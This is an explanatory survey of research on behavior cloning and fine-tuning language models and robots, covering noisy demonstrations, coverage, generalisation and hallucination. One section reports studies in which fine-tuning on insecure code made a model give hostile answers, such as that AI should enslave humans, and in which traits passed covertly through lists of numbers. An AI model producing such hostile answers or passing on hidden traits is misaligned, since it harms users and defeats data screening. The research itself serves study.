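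A cloned model can also combine facts from different demonstrators to answer questions that none of them could answer alone. Abreu and colleagues gave a 1-billion-parameter Llama model questions that needed one fact from each of two specialists. It answered 34% correctly, while a shortcut based on which names often occur together would have scored 20%. When the model wrote out the intermediate fact first, it scored above 60%, because each step was then a question that some demonstrator could have answered.

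Collectors of data sometimes know who gave which answer, and this can help where voting doesn't. In one of their tests with real crowd workers, Ghiasvand and colleagues used Wikipedia comments that the workers had labelled as toxic, neutral or healthy. They kept the 150 workers who agreed most with a reference standard and the 150 who agreed least. Training the 250-million-parameter Flan-T5 on all the labels gave 70.8% accuracy. Taking a majority vote on each comment first lowered this to 66.6%. Their own method learns a degree of trust β for each worker while it trains the model, and treats each label as partly the model's own prediction and partly a blind guess among K options:

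P(label) = β π(label | question) + (1 − β)/K

This raised accuracy to 73.1%.

On the two-option test in the table, the same method raised accuracy from 26% to 76%, which is more than the formula can explain. The two bad annotators outnumbered the good one and erred consistently, so treating them as reliable would have given the lowest loss. Flan-T5 could presumably answer many of the questions correctly before training, so it started close enough to the right answers to stay there. If a model lacks that ability, learning which annotators are reliable can fail, as voting does, when most of them are consistently wrong.

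### One clean demonstration in 150

Averaging out mistakes requires many answers to the same question. In a long demonstration, each mistake leads to a different situation, and demonstrations without any mistakes become rare. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the probability that a 500-token demonstration contains no mistakes is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, worked out what this does to cloning. Their title answers the one by Foster and colleagues, and Adam Block is an author of both papers. They describe a noisy demonstrator as

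π_η(a | s) = (1 − η) π*(a | s) + η ν(a | s)

Here a is an action, s is a situation, π* is the demonstrator without noise, ν is a source of corrupted actions, and η is the chance at each step that the action comes from ν. The recordings come from π_η, but the goal is to do as well as π*, so a model can copy the recorded behaviour perfectly and still fail. Foster and colleagues instead compared the model with the demonstrator as recorded, so they did not penalise it for copying the demonstrator's flaws.

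The paper's worst case is a task of H steps with two candidate policies that differ only at the last step. A corrupted action before then leads to a dead end, where the two policies act alike. A recording can therefore help distinguish them only if none of its first H − 1 actions is corrupted, which has probability (1 − η)^(H−1), where η is the chance that noise corrupts any one action. With 5% noise and 500 steps, that is about one recording in 130 billion. A learner without such a recording can only guess which policy is right, and if it guesses wrong, it gets the last step wrong every time.

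With enough data, cloning can still recover the clean policy, provided that the learner knows η and ν and corrects for them. For a deterministic clean demonstrator, the number of demonstrations that suffices is of order

(1 − η)^−(H+2) · log|Π| / ε

where |Π| is again the number of candidate policies and ε is the squared Hellinger distance one is willing to accept between the model's trajectories and the clean demonstrator's. The result for clean demonstrations has the same form without the first factor. At 500 tokens, that factor is 1.7 for noise of 0.1% per token, 155 for 1%, and about 150 billion for 5%. Noise becomes a serious problem once a typical demonstration contains more than about one error.

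In the worst case, no method that learns from recordings alone can avoid the exponential growth. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations such a method needs can grow as (1 − η)^−(H+1). They state this result only for very small ε, but the dead-end example shows the same difficulty at ordinary levels of accuracy.

Scattered errors can average out again if the model writes the attempt itself and the noisy demonstrator only supplies, at each point, the token it would have written next. The noise then affects the demonstrator's advice but not the text it is responding to. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of attempts needed in this setting grows no faster than H². If the clean demonstrator is deterministic, the number does not depend on H, even if η and ν are unknown. This result requires the right action to remain more probable than any wrong one at every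 step despite the noise, which is the same condition it needs to win a vote.

For demonstrators who are not deterministic, the on-policy method's H² guarantee is weaker at low noise than the guarantee for recordings alone. Ignoring constants, 1% noise over 500 tokens gives a factor of about 15,000 for recordings alone and 250,000 for the on-policy method. In longer or noisier tasks, the on-policy guarantee is the stronger one. The algorithms in the proofs keep a separate weight for every candidate policy, which is impossible for a neural network, so the experiments used ordinary gradient training on a loss suggested by the theory.

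### Sums with random endings

In one experiment, Sriraman and colleagues trained small transformers to add 31 digits modulo 7 (keeping only the remainder after division by 7) and to write the running total after each digit. At each step, the noisy demonstrator had a 20% chance of writing a random digit. After its first wrong total, it wrote only random digits. About 8,800 of the 3 million training demonstrations (0.29%) contained no error. On average, a demonstration gave about five correct totals before its first error.

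Cloning learned nothing useful from the noisy demonstrations. Standard on-policy distillation, in which the model samples its own attempts, also failed because the model soon made mistakes, after which the demonstrator's advice was random too. The variant that Sriraman and colleagues propose always continues the attempt with the model's most likely token, and it reached perfect accuracy. When the demonstrations contained no noise, cloning learned fastest.

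The random endings deliberately make this a worst case. When Sriraman and colleagues varied the length and the noise, a little noise sometimes improved cloning. They compare this to earlier work in which noisy recordings made robots' behaviour more robust by exposing them to unusual situations. Such exposure can only be part of the reason here, because this demonstrator never showed how to recover from a mistake.

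Sriraman and colleagues' second experiment used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The demonstrator was Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, and the student was the 270-million-parameter version, which started at 9% accuracy. With the demonstrator at temperature 1, where it solved 60% of the test problems, every on-policy method did much better than cloning, and the best reached about 40%. To make the demonstrations noisy, they raised the demonstrator's temperature to 4, at which it solved none of the problems and often produced strings of random characters. Cloning and standard on-policy distillation then fell to zero, but the proposed method, surprisingly, still raised the student above its starting accuracy. However, a demonstrator that writes gibberish is very different from one that errs on one token in a hundred, so the experiment is weak evidence about ordinary noisy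 data.

The harm a mistake does depends on what the demonstrator does next. The chess games were long and full of blunders, but cloning still worked because a player who has just lost a knight keeps looking for the best move in the new position. Likewise, a written solution with a wrong sum in its third line may contain sound arithmetic after that. The exponential bound applies to demonstrators whose mistakes leave nothing worth learning in the steps that follow. Some recordings of agents are like this, such as when an agent edits the wrong file and spends its remaining steps testing it.

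### Mistakes with a pattern

Random noise in demonstrations makes a model less reliable, but mistakes that follow a pattern can teach it behaviour its trainers never intended, even on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected from cloning, but it also gave hostile answers to unrelated questions, for example saying that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original GPT-4o never did.

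Training on the same answers did not make the model hostile when the user's message said that the insecure code was for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the hostility. A likely explanation is that the model learned what sort of writer would give such an answer to such a request, and a writer who hides flaws from an unsuspecting user is malicious in other matters too. The log loss doesn't rule this out, because it measures only how well the model fits the demonstrations, not how it behaves elsewhere.

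The effect also occurs with demonstrations other than code. Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it with bad medical, risky financial and dangerous sports advice in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared in models with only half a billion parameters. It seems easy to undo once someone notices it. OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples was enough.

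A model can even pick up a trait from demonstrations that contain no visible mistake. For *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and removed any other text. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. The trait generally did not pass between models with different base models, so the numbers can't have contained a message that any reader could decode.

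Cloud and colleagues explain this mathematically. Suppose a teacher is produced by taking one small training step from the student's starting parameters. Training the student for a small step on any of the teacher's outputs, whatever their subject, then moves it towards the teacher, or at least not away from it. The proof covers only small steps, whereas the experiments used full fine-tuning, but it explains why the starting point matters. Screening demonstrations for harmful content therefore does not guarantee that a model trained on them will be safe.

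### What makes a demonstration good?

Correctness is not enough to define the quality of a demonstration if wrong demonstrations can be harmless and correct-looking ones can do harm. For a time, researchers usually dealt with this by carefully selecting demonstrations by hand. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 chosen examples. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model gets almost all its knowledge from pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it a style of answering.

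Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) ran a larger and more controlled comparison in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape…*. They trained 1,070 models from 12 base models of roughly 7 billion parameters, mostly on samples of 1,000 examples from each of ten datasets. LIMA's hand-picked examples brought no substantial gain over samples from Alpaca and UltraChat, which OpenAI's models had written. The models were much smaller than those in the earlier study, and most of the scores came from standard tests rather than human judges, so this doesn't refute the earlier result. But it suggests that hand-picked examples have no general advantage over machine-written ones.

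In the same experiments, correct demonstrations were not always useful. One of the sources was FLAN, a collection of older language tasks with known answers, such as reading comprehension and trivia. Training on FLAN lowered scores on most tests, except one whose questions resembled FLAN's.

The best predictor of improvement was the text's perplexity under the base model, which predicted gains better than similarity of topic between the training data and the test. Perplexity is e raised to the average log loss per token, so a loss of 1 nat gives a perplexity of about 2.7. Datasets with lower perplexity tended to improve the models more. A plausible reason is that demonstrations close to what a model would write anyway can teach it a task without disturbing the rest of its behaviour. But data quality can't depend on low perplexity alone, because text with the lowest possible perplexity, 1,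 has zero loss and training on it would change nothing.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research suggesting that the quality of a reasoning demonstration also depends on the model being trained. Several studies found that models do much worse when trained on answers without the reasoning. Many also found that longer reasoning helps more than short reasoning, but one study found that accuracy rises with length only up to a point and then falls. The best length was longer for harder problems and shorter for more capable models.

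The survey also cites a study by Chandra and colleagues (2025), in which models could learn better from reasoning that a language model had paraphrased than from reasoning that people had constructed, even when the paraphrase contained errors. This fits the finding on perplexity, since a language model's wording is likely to be closer than a person's to what another language model would write. It also fits the chess result, because a flawed solution can still contain many good steps.

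### Sixty-two poor demonstrations for forty good ones

Perplexity predicts whether a dataset will help, but it doesn't measure how many poor demonstrations are as useful as one good one. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, measured this for simulated robot arms. They used public recordings of two experienced and two inexperienced people steering the arm remotely. For each group, they trained cloned policies on 12 to 100 demonstrations and fitted a curve of success rate against the number of demonstrations. The horizontal gap between the two curves shows how many times as many demonstrations from the inexperienced group are needed to reach the same success rate.

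Placing a square nut on a rod within 25 seconds required 1.55 times as many demonstrations when they came from inexperienced operators, so about 62 of theirs were as useful as 40 from experienced operators. The inexperienced operators also took almost twice as long to record each demonstration. If recording time is the only cost, hiring them saves money only if they earn less than a third of the experienced operators' hourly pay.

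The exchange rate depended heavily on how Guo and colleagues defined success. With a time limit of 100 seconds instead of 25, it fell from 1.55 to 1.11. The inexperienced operators had been more slow than inaccurate, and the model copied their slowness. After grasping the nut, it took about twice as long to finish as a model trained on the experienced operators. In a second task, moving a can between bins, the exchange rate fell only from 1.88 to 1.61, so most of the difference there was not due to speed. Testing the nut task only with a generous time limit would have missed much of the weakness in the inexperienced operators' demonstrations, but a strict limit would have overstated that weakness for uses where speed matters little.

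Mixing the two groups raised the number of demonstrations needed by more than either ratio implies. If each weaker demonstration counted as 1/1.55 of a good one, a half-and-half set for the nut task would need 1.22 times as many demonstrations as a good set. It needed 13% more than that (95% interval 6% to 21%), and the penalty was about the same at every time limit from 20 to 200 seconds. The penalty remained when Guo and colleagues drew every demonstration equally often, so it was not due only to the slow recordings being longer and supplying more of the training samples.

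With 100 demonstrations and 100 seconds, the model trained on the mixed set succeeded in 47% of attempts, compared with 52% for the model trained only on the weaker operators' data. Guo and colleagues did not establish why. The operators may have moved in different ways, and a model trained on all of them may have switched between styles that don't combine well within one attempt. Similarly, with 40 demonstrations, a model trained on one experienced operator's recordings succeeded more often than a model trained on recordings from both experienced operators.

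## What does a cloned model do in situations the demonstrations do not cover?

In situations its demonstrations do not cover, a cloned language model relies on what it learned in pretraining, as altered by fine-tuning. Its behaviour may be sensible or badly wrong, and the training loss doesn't show which. More varied demonstrations often help, but they can also make a model worse.

Demonstrations can leave three kinds of gaps. For example, an agent might learn to book train tickets from recordings of skilled clerks. The recordings may not include some situations, such as a sold-out train. They may include a situation but omit some of the actions clerks sometimes take in it, such as splitting a journey into two cheaper tickets. They may also lack recoveries from errors, because skilled clerks seldom pick the wrong date and so seldom show how to change it. Recording more skilled clerks will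 eventually fill the first two gaps but will add few examples of recovery, which the agent will need when it makes errors of its own.

### What the loss leaves open

Two policies that give the same probabilities in the recorded situations have the same log loss, however much they differ elsewhere. If a model kept a separate table entry for each situation, training would leave the entries for unrecorded situations blank.

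A language model uses the same parameters for every situation, so training on one prompt also changes its answers to others. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained parameters, so in a new situation the model behaves as the pretrained model would have, apart from these side effects. This can work well. For example, a model that learned French and fractions in pretraining may not need a demonstration to answer a French question about fractions.

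The side effects depend on which rule the model has learned. Several rules may fit the demonstrations equally well, as following the road and following the ditch did for ALVINN. If every prompt in a card game states that a jack counts as 10, the rules "count a jack as 10" and "count a jack as whatever the prompt says" have the same loss. They give different answers only when a prompt states a different value.

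### ChatGPT's style without its knowledge

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, collected mainly from public websites. About 70 crowd workers, who did not know which model had written which answer, rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

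Factual questions gave a different picture. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, where ChatGPT scored 31.

| Base model | Before fine-tuning | After broad ChatGPT conversations | After 6,000 short factual answers from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Training on broad conversations lowered the models' test scores, while training on a small set of 6,000 demonstrations that resembled the test raised them. ChatGPT wrote new questions for this set from a few examples, so the gain probably came from teaching the models to use facts they already knew.

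Style transferred much more easily. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model, which had 13 billion parameters or fewer, also did so 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens, it did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%. The models also copied ChatGPT's caution and produced less toxic text. A simple explanation is that nearly every conversation demonstrates the style, while any particular fact appears in few of them or none.

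Gudibande and colleagues concluded that better base models would help far more than further imitation. This was fair for the datasets of the time, which were about a thousandth the size of the pretraining data. The researchers also said that matching ChatGPT broadly would take a much larger and more varied dataset, and developers have since built such datasets. Amazon's 2026 recipe used 27 billion response tokens, 180 times as many as the largest dataset in Gudibande's study.

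### Jacks, queens and kings

A second dispute concerns whether SFT can teach a general rule at all. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game where the player combines four numbers to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, as the prompt explained. In a second task, the model followed walking directions through a city. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right".

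Chu and colleagues took a lightly fine-tuned model and trained it further with either SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows the share of card problems solved, or of navigation steps chosen correctly, under the new rules.

| Task | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
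| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, shown as pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The same happened when only the pictures changed. Training on black cards with SFT lowered the model's success rate on red cards from 23.6% to 13.7%, while training with RL raised it to 41.2%.

RL's gains in these experiments depended partly on a program that checked each attempt and returned comments, which the model could use to revise its answer. When Chu and colleagues allowed one check per problem, RL improved performance under the new card values by about half a percentage point, compared with six points when they allowed ten. RL also needed SFT first, because the base model gave rambling answers that the program could not score. But after too much SFT, RL could not restore performance under new rules.

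In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), Lin, Sang and colleagues traced much of the failure to training prompts that never varied. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After SFT on answers alone, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 92% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles. It solved none when the prompt renamed the moves, for example using "1" for "up".

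To find out why, Lin and colleagues built a "fake" version in which the prompt gave the new names but the program still accepted only the old ones. The model succeeded 90% of the time, so it could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the instructions, which had been the same in every demonstration. The researchers then gave the moves random names in each demonstration and defined them in the prompt. After this training, the model solved 85–91% of puzzles with unfamiliar names and none in the fake version.

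Varied prompts taught the model to read the rules, but did little for harder problems. For those, Lin and colleagues added worked reasoning to the demonstrations. These are the Llama model's success rates in the card game:

| Training | Face cards count as 10 | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | Five cards instead of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 71% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
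| SFT on answers, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT on worked reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% | 18% |
| SFT on worked reasoning, varied rules | 97% | 93% | 89% | 23% |
| RL after brief SFT | 92% | 87% | 76% | 37% |

Worked reasoning made a large difference even without varied rules. Writing out the value of each card before calculating gives the model a step at which to use the prompt, which a bare answer doesn't. In Sokoban, however, the Llama model solved only 21–43% of puzzles with renamed moves with worked reasoning alone, and it needed varied prompts too.

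The worked solutions came from another model, Qwen3-8B, which Lin and colleagues had first trained with RL on each task. They sampled 16 solutions per problem and kept the correct ones. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can pass on a general skill that RL has already produced, but it covers only two tasks and two base models.

The two sides differed more in their training data than in their findings. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that Chu and colleagues did not train on long worked reasoning, and that other influential comparisons used only short training runs. Many such comparisons also test whether a model keeps its old abilities, which is a separate question from whether it gains new general ones.

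*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) attributes the failure to the training objective rather than the data, because SFT also failed when the demonstrations included mistakes. But adding mistakes doesn't vary the rules, so this result doesn't rule out Lin and colleagues' explanation. Wu and colleagues (2025), whom the paper cites, provide better evidence that the objective matters. They multiplied each token's loss by the model's own probability for that token, so that low-probability tokens had less influence. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 6.7% before fine-tuning, 2.5% after ordinary SFT and 8.6% after the modified version.

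SFT on bare answers under one fixed set of instructions tends to produce a model that ignores the instructions, and RL on the same problems is less likely to do so. This conclusion is narrower than the slogan "SFT memorises, RL generalises", because SFT can teach rules in some settings. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) likewise reports that SFT can generalise as well as RL, given enough demonstrations from a suitable source. For models that handle images, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes narrowing the gap between SFT and RL by filtering the demonstrations.

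### Actions that later training never tries

RL usually follows SFT, so a cloned model also has to be a good starting point for RL. The highest-scoring model is not always the best starting point. Yu and colleagues cite evidence that models from an early stage of SFT can work better than models from a later stage.

RL can only reward actions the model tries. Suppose a demonstrator uses method A 95% of the time and method B 5% of the time, and both work equally well on the recorded tasks. In 20 demonstrations, there is a 36% chance that B never appears. If it doesn't, a model that copies the recorded proportions will always use A. Its average score on those tasks will match the demonstrator's, but if B is better on a new task, RL on the model's own attempts will never reinforce it.

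Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, give this kind of coverage a number, γ. A policy π has coverage γ if, for every situation s and action a,

π(a | s) ≥ γ π_demo(a | s)

where π_demo is the demonstrator's policy. At γ = 0.01, the model may need 100 times as many attempts as the demonstrator to produce a given action. For a model that keeps a table of situations and copies the recorded frequencies, they cite a proof that no other method using demonstrations alone can guarantee a substantially better average score. Yet they construct tasks in which, with too few demonstrations, such a model misses an essential action at least half the time. No number of its own attempts can then provide the information needed to find the best policy.

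Adding random actions everywhere would restore coverage, but would also spoil situations in which the model already knows what to do. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead add variety where the data is thin. They start by treating all possible demonstrator policies as equally likely, and then average them according to how well each explains the recordings. For a situation that appears in the data, the average gives action a the probability

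(times a was recorded + 1) / (times the situation was recorded + A)

where A is the number of possible actions. The final policy is mostly the ordinary cloned policy, with a small share of this average mixed in.

For a ten-step task with ten possible actions and 90 demonstrations, the formula in Wagenmaker and colleagues' theorem sets that share at a tenth. If a situation occurs in all 90 demonstrations and the demonstrator always takes the same action, the final policy repeats that action 99.1% of the time and tries each of the others 0.1% of the time. If a situation occurs only twice, again with the same action both times, the policy repeats that action 92.5% of the time and tries each of the others 0.8% of the time, so it explores about eight times as much where it has less evidence. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that this policy keeps the same guarantee on average score as ordinary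 cloning, up to a constant, with close to the best coverage possible.

Robots' movements are continuous, so counting identical actions doesn't work for them. The practical version has these steps:

1. Make many copies of the dataset, each by drawing demonstrations at random with replacement, and train a simple predictor of the action on each copy.
2. In each recorded situation, measure how much the predictors disagree.
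3. Train the final policy on the original demonstrations, adding random noise to each action in proportion to the disagreement, with fresh noise each time.
4. Improve that policy with RL or a related method.

On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, ordinary cloning succeeded 22.2% of the time and the new method 23.5%. The researchers then let each policy make 2,000 attempts, trained a second model to estimate which actions led to success, and used it to choose among several actions the policy proposed at each step. Success rose to 36.3% for ordinary cloning and 63.4% for the new method. Adding equal noise in all situations gave 47.6%. On a real robot arm trained on ten demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot, the same procedure raised ordinary cloning from 3 successes in 20 attempts to 5, and the new method from 7 to 13.

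A further test on one simulated task tried each use of the wider policy separately. The success rate was 29% when the policy was used only to collect the attempts, and 83% when it was used only to propose actions at the end. On that task, at least, the benefit came from having better actions to choose from rather than from more informative practice.

Wagenmaker and colleagues leave open whether the method would help language models. The practical version relies on small changes to a movement, and a token can't be changed slightly in the same way.

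### When the log loss falls and coverage gets worse

A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so in text the danger is that a good answer becomes too rare to appear in any reasonable number of attempts. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this by the share of the demonstrator's answers that the model makes at least N times rarer:

Cov_N = P[π_demo(y | x) / π(y | x) ≥ N]

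Here x is a prompt and y is a complete answer drawn from the demonstrator. Lower values are better. If the demonstrator's answers are good, this share largely determines how well a program does when it samples about N answers and keeps the best.

The log loss depends on an average, so it can improve while this share gets worse. Suppose that, early in training, a model gives each of the demonstrator's answers 20 times less often than the demonstrator does. Later, it gives 95% of them only 5 times less often, but the remaining 5% a thousand times less often. The KL divergence falls from 3.0 nats to 1.9, so the log loss falls too. But Cov₁₀₀ rises from zero to 5%, because a hundred attempts will now rarely produce the answers in the second group. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph problem, the KL divergence fell steadily while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage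 predicted success better than the KL divergence did.

Their main theorem shows that, given enough data, log-loss training improves coverage faster than it improves the loss, and that coverage does not depend on answer length the way the loss does. The theorem assumes that the model can represent the demonstrator and that the data already contains good answers to the task, so it does not apply to situations the data leaves out. Wagenmaker and colleagues describe their result as complementary because it shows that coverage can fail when there are few demonstrations.

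### Why more varied situations can hurt

*Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023) shows that when demonstrations are varied to cover more situations, the source of the variety matters. The researchers added two kinds of noise to scripted demonstrations of two simulated tasks, steering a point around an obstacle and placing a square nut on a peg. Noise in the system pushed the robot off course after it had chosen an action, so the recorded action was still right for the situation. Noise in the demonstrator's policy changed the action itself. The researchers matched the amounts so that both kinds produced the same spread of situations.

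With large datasets, moderate noise in either the actions or the system often helped. Noise in the actions did much more harm than the matching noise in the system when datasets were small, because the model had too few examples to average it out. In the nut task, even noise in the system became harmful beyond a certain level, because it spread the demonstrations too thinly over many situations.

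Human recordings of the nut task also showed that variety alone is a poor predictor of how well cloning works. With 100 demonstrations from each group, cloning succeeded 36% of the time for the best operators, 12% for the middle group and 2% for the worst, whose recordings contained the most varied situations. Belkhale and colleagues expected inconsistent actions to explain the difference, but their measure of inconsistency was lowest for the worst group. They suspect that the measure missed larger differences in approach, such as grasping different parts of the nut. The evidence that consistent actions help therefore comes mainly from the scripted experiments.

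This also explains why giving the moves in Sokoban random names was harmless. The random names made the demonstrations more varied, but the right action stayed just as clear because each prompt defined the names it used.

### Recording recoveries on purpose

Skilled demonstrators will show how to recover if something pushes them off course. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple way to do this with robots. Software adds a small random disturbance to each of the demonstrator's commands before the robot carries it out, but records the original command. The robot drifts, the demonstrator corrects it, and the recording contains a correct action for a situation that would otherwise be missing. ALVINN's shifted pictures served the same purpose, but this method needs no geometry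 to work out the corrections.

Some of the recordings should be free of disturbances. Otherwise, the model learns mostly from situations off the demonstrator's normal route and may not follow that route accurately.

In unstable systems, where small deviations grow by themselves, a model trained on ordinary demonstrations can, in the worst case, make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, whatever the learning method. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with an equal mix of disturbed and undisturbed recordings, the total error is at most proportional to the task's length times the model's error on that mix. The proof assumes that the demonstrator can recover from small disturbances, and that the robot's motion and the demonstrator's and model's policies change smoothly from one situation to the next.

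In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the method did about as well as DAgger, in which the demonstrator labels situations the model has reached. The method needed only one round of recording, done before any model existed. When the disturbances were large, recording the disturbed commands instead of the intended ones led to very poor results.

The method suits robots because random disturbances to a robot's commands resemble the model's own errors in those commands. A random wrong token in an essay or proof, however, looks little like a language model's typical mistake. Demonstrations of recovery in text would therefore need to show someone noticing and correcting a realistic error, such as a plausible but false step in a calculation.

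## Why can copying well-informed people teach a model to claim knowledge it lacks?

Even demonstrations that cover every relevant situation can leave out what the demonstrator knew. People who know an answer usually state it without hedging. A model that copies them learns to answer without hedging too, even when it can only guess. Researchers disagree about how many of language models' hallucinations (plausible but false statements) arise this way.

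### One right answer in ten

Let x be the situation as the record shows it, and let z be a relevant fact that the demonstrator knew but the record omits. Nobody needs to keep z from the model, as they would with private information; it just isn't there. The demonstrator chooses action a with probability π_demo(a | x, z). The model sees only x, so the policy with the lowest log loss averages the demonstrator's behaviour over the possible values of z:

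π(a | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) π_demo(a | x, z)

Here P(z | x) is the probability of each value of z when the record shows x.

Suppose users ask where little-known painters were born, and the people writing the demonstrations know every answer. They write sentences like "Her birthplace was Turin" and never "I'm not sure". For a new painter, the model can only narrow the birthplace to ten equally likely towns. The policy that best fits the demonstrations then confidently names each town with probability 0.1 and never says "I'm not sure", so its answer is right only one time in ten.

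Every demonstration in this example is correct, so filtering out mistakes changes nothing. Lowering the temperature doesn't help either, because all the towns are equally probable. The log loss even penalizes hedging. A model that spreads its probability evenly over ten towns has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, and moving half of that probability to "I'm not sure" would add another 0.7.

The question about the painter has only one answer, but the model never learned it. Leo Gao's essay *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated* (2021) treats this kind of ignorance and a gap in the record as the same problem. Gao points out that sampling from the average is equivalent to guessing z and then acting as confidently as if one had seen it. The same problem arises when the model and the demonstrator differ in skill. A demonstrator who is good at mental arithmetic seldom uses a calculator, and a model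 that is worse at arithmetic will copy that habit and get sums wrong. A model that is better informed than the demonstrator will copy questions it doesn't need to ask. Gao's main worry is that the output gives no sign that anything was missing.

### The model's guess as evidence

A model can guess and then treat its guess as something it has found out. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this self-delusion and illustrate it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. In the recorded demonstrations, an expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it, so anyone watching can infer where the prize is from the expert's choice.

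A model trained on the recordings doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it then interprets its own choice as it would the expert's, it concludes that the prize must be in that box and predicts a win with certainty. The true probability is one half. The error lies in the second factor of the usual rule for updating beliefs:

P(z | a) ∝ P(z) π_demo(a | z)

That factor belongs there only if whoever chose a knew z. For the model's own actions, it should drop out, leaving P(z) unchanged. Statisticians call an action treated this way an intervention. The model can still learn from what happens after the action, such as finding a frog.

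This error can outweigh contrary evidence. In a second example from Ortega and colleagues, an expert plays five slot machines, knowing which is best. The expert chooses the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best machine pays out on 75% of plays and the others on 25%. Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The probability it assigns to machine 3 being the best should fall from 20% to about 8%. If it also counts its own choice as evidence, that probability rises to 33%. In two of the three 20-round runs they show, a model making this error settled on a wrong machine. When Ortega and colleagues treated the model's past actions as interventions, all three runs ended mostly on the best one.

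A language model has the same problem because the text it continues includes its own earlier words as well as the user's. After writing that the painter came from Turin, it predicts what a writer who knew this would say next, perhaps something about her training there. Chat formats mark which turns are the model's, but well-informed writers wrote those turns in the demonstrations, so the marking alone doesn't teach the model to treat its own statements as less reliable.

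Unlike the compounding errors discussed earlier, this problem can't be removed with more data or a larger model. Ortega and colleagues say the effect is negligible when the observations reveal z, as when the user pastes in the painter's biography. Otherwise, someone who knows z has to show the model what they would do after its own guess. A recording can't show this, because it continues from the demonstrator's action. Switching to a recording that begins with the model's action doesn't help, because z may have been different there. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from recordings alone in this setting as an open problem that requires assumptions about what is hidden.

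### The brake light

A cloned model can also fail when the record contains everything the demonstrator used. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, imagine a model that learns to drive from recordings of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model learns to brake when the light is on, a rule that predicts the recorded braking very well. On the road it drives badly, because the light is an effect of braking and stays off until someone brakes.

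Causal confusion differs from hidden information, where the model sees too little. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains that a causally confused model sees all of the demonstrator's inputs but cannot tell which of them caused the action. Removing information can therefore improve the policy. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving game. Models that also saw the car's recent path predicted held-out demonstrations better than models that did not, but they drove little more than half as far and had about twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied widely.

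To find the true causes of the expert's actions, de Haan and colleagues train one network that can act with any subset of its inputs hidden. They then either ask the expert what to do in situations where the subsets disagree, or run the candidate policies and see which earns the most reward. Both methods need more than the recorded demonstrations. The problem persists, and *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls the wider family of such failures a "standing hazard" of imitation learning. Its examples include driving policies that learn a stopped car stays stopped, and robot policies that follow the camera's viewpoint and ignore their instructions. Researchers have found separate fixes for several cases, but no fix has been shown to work on another case.

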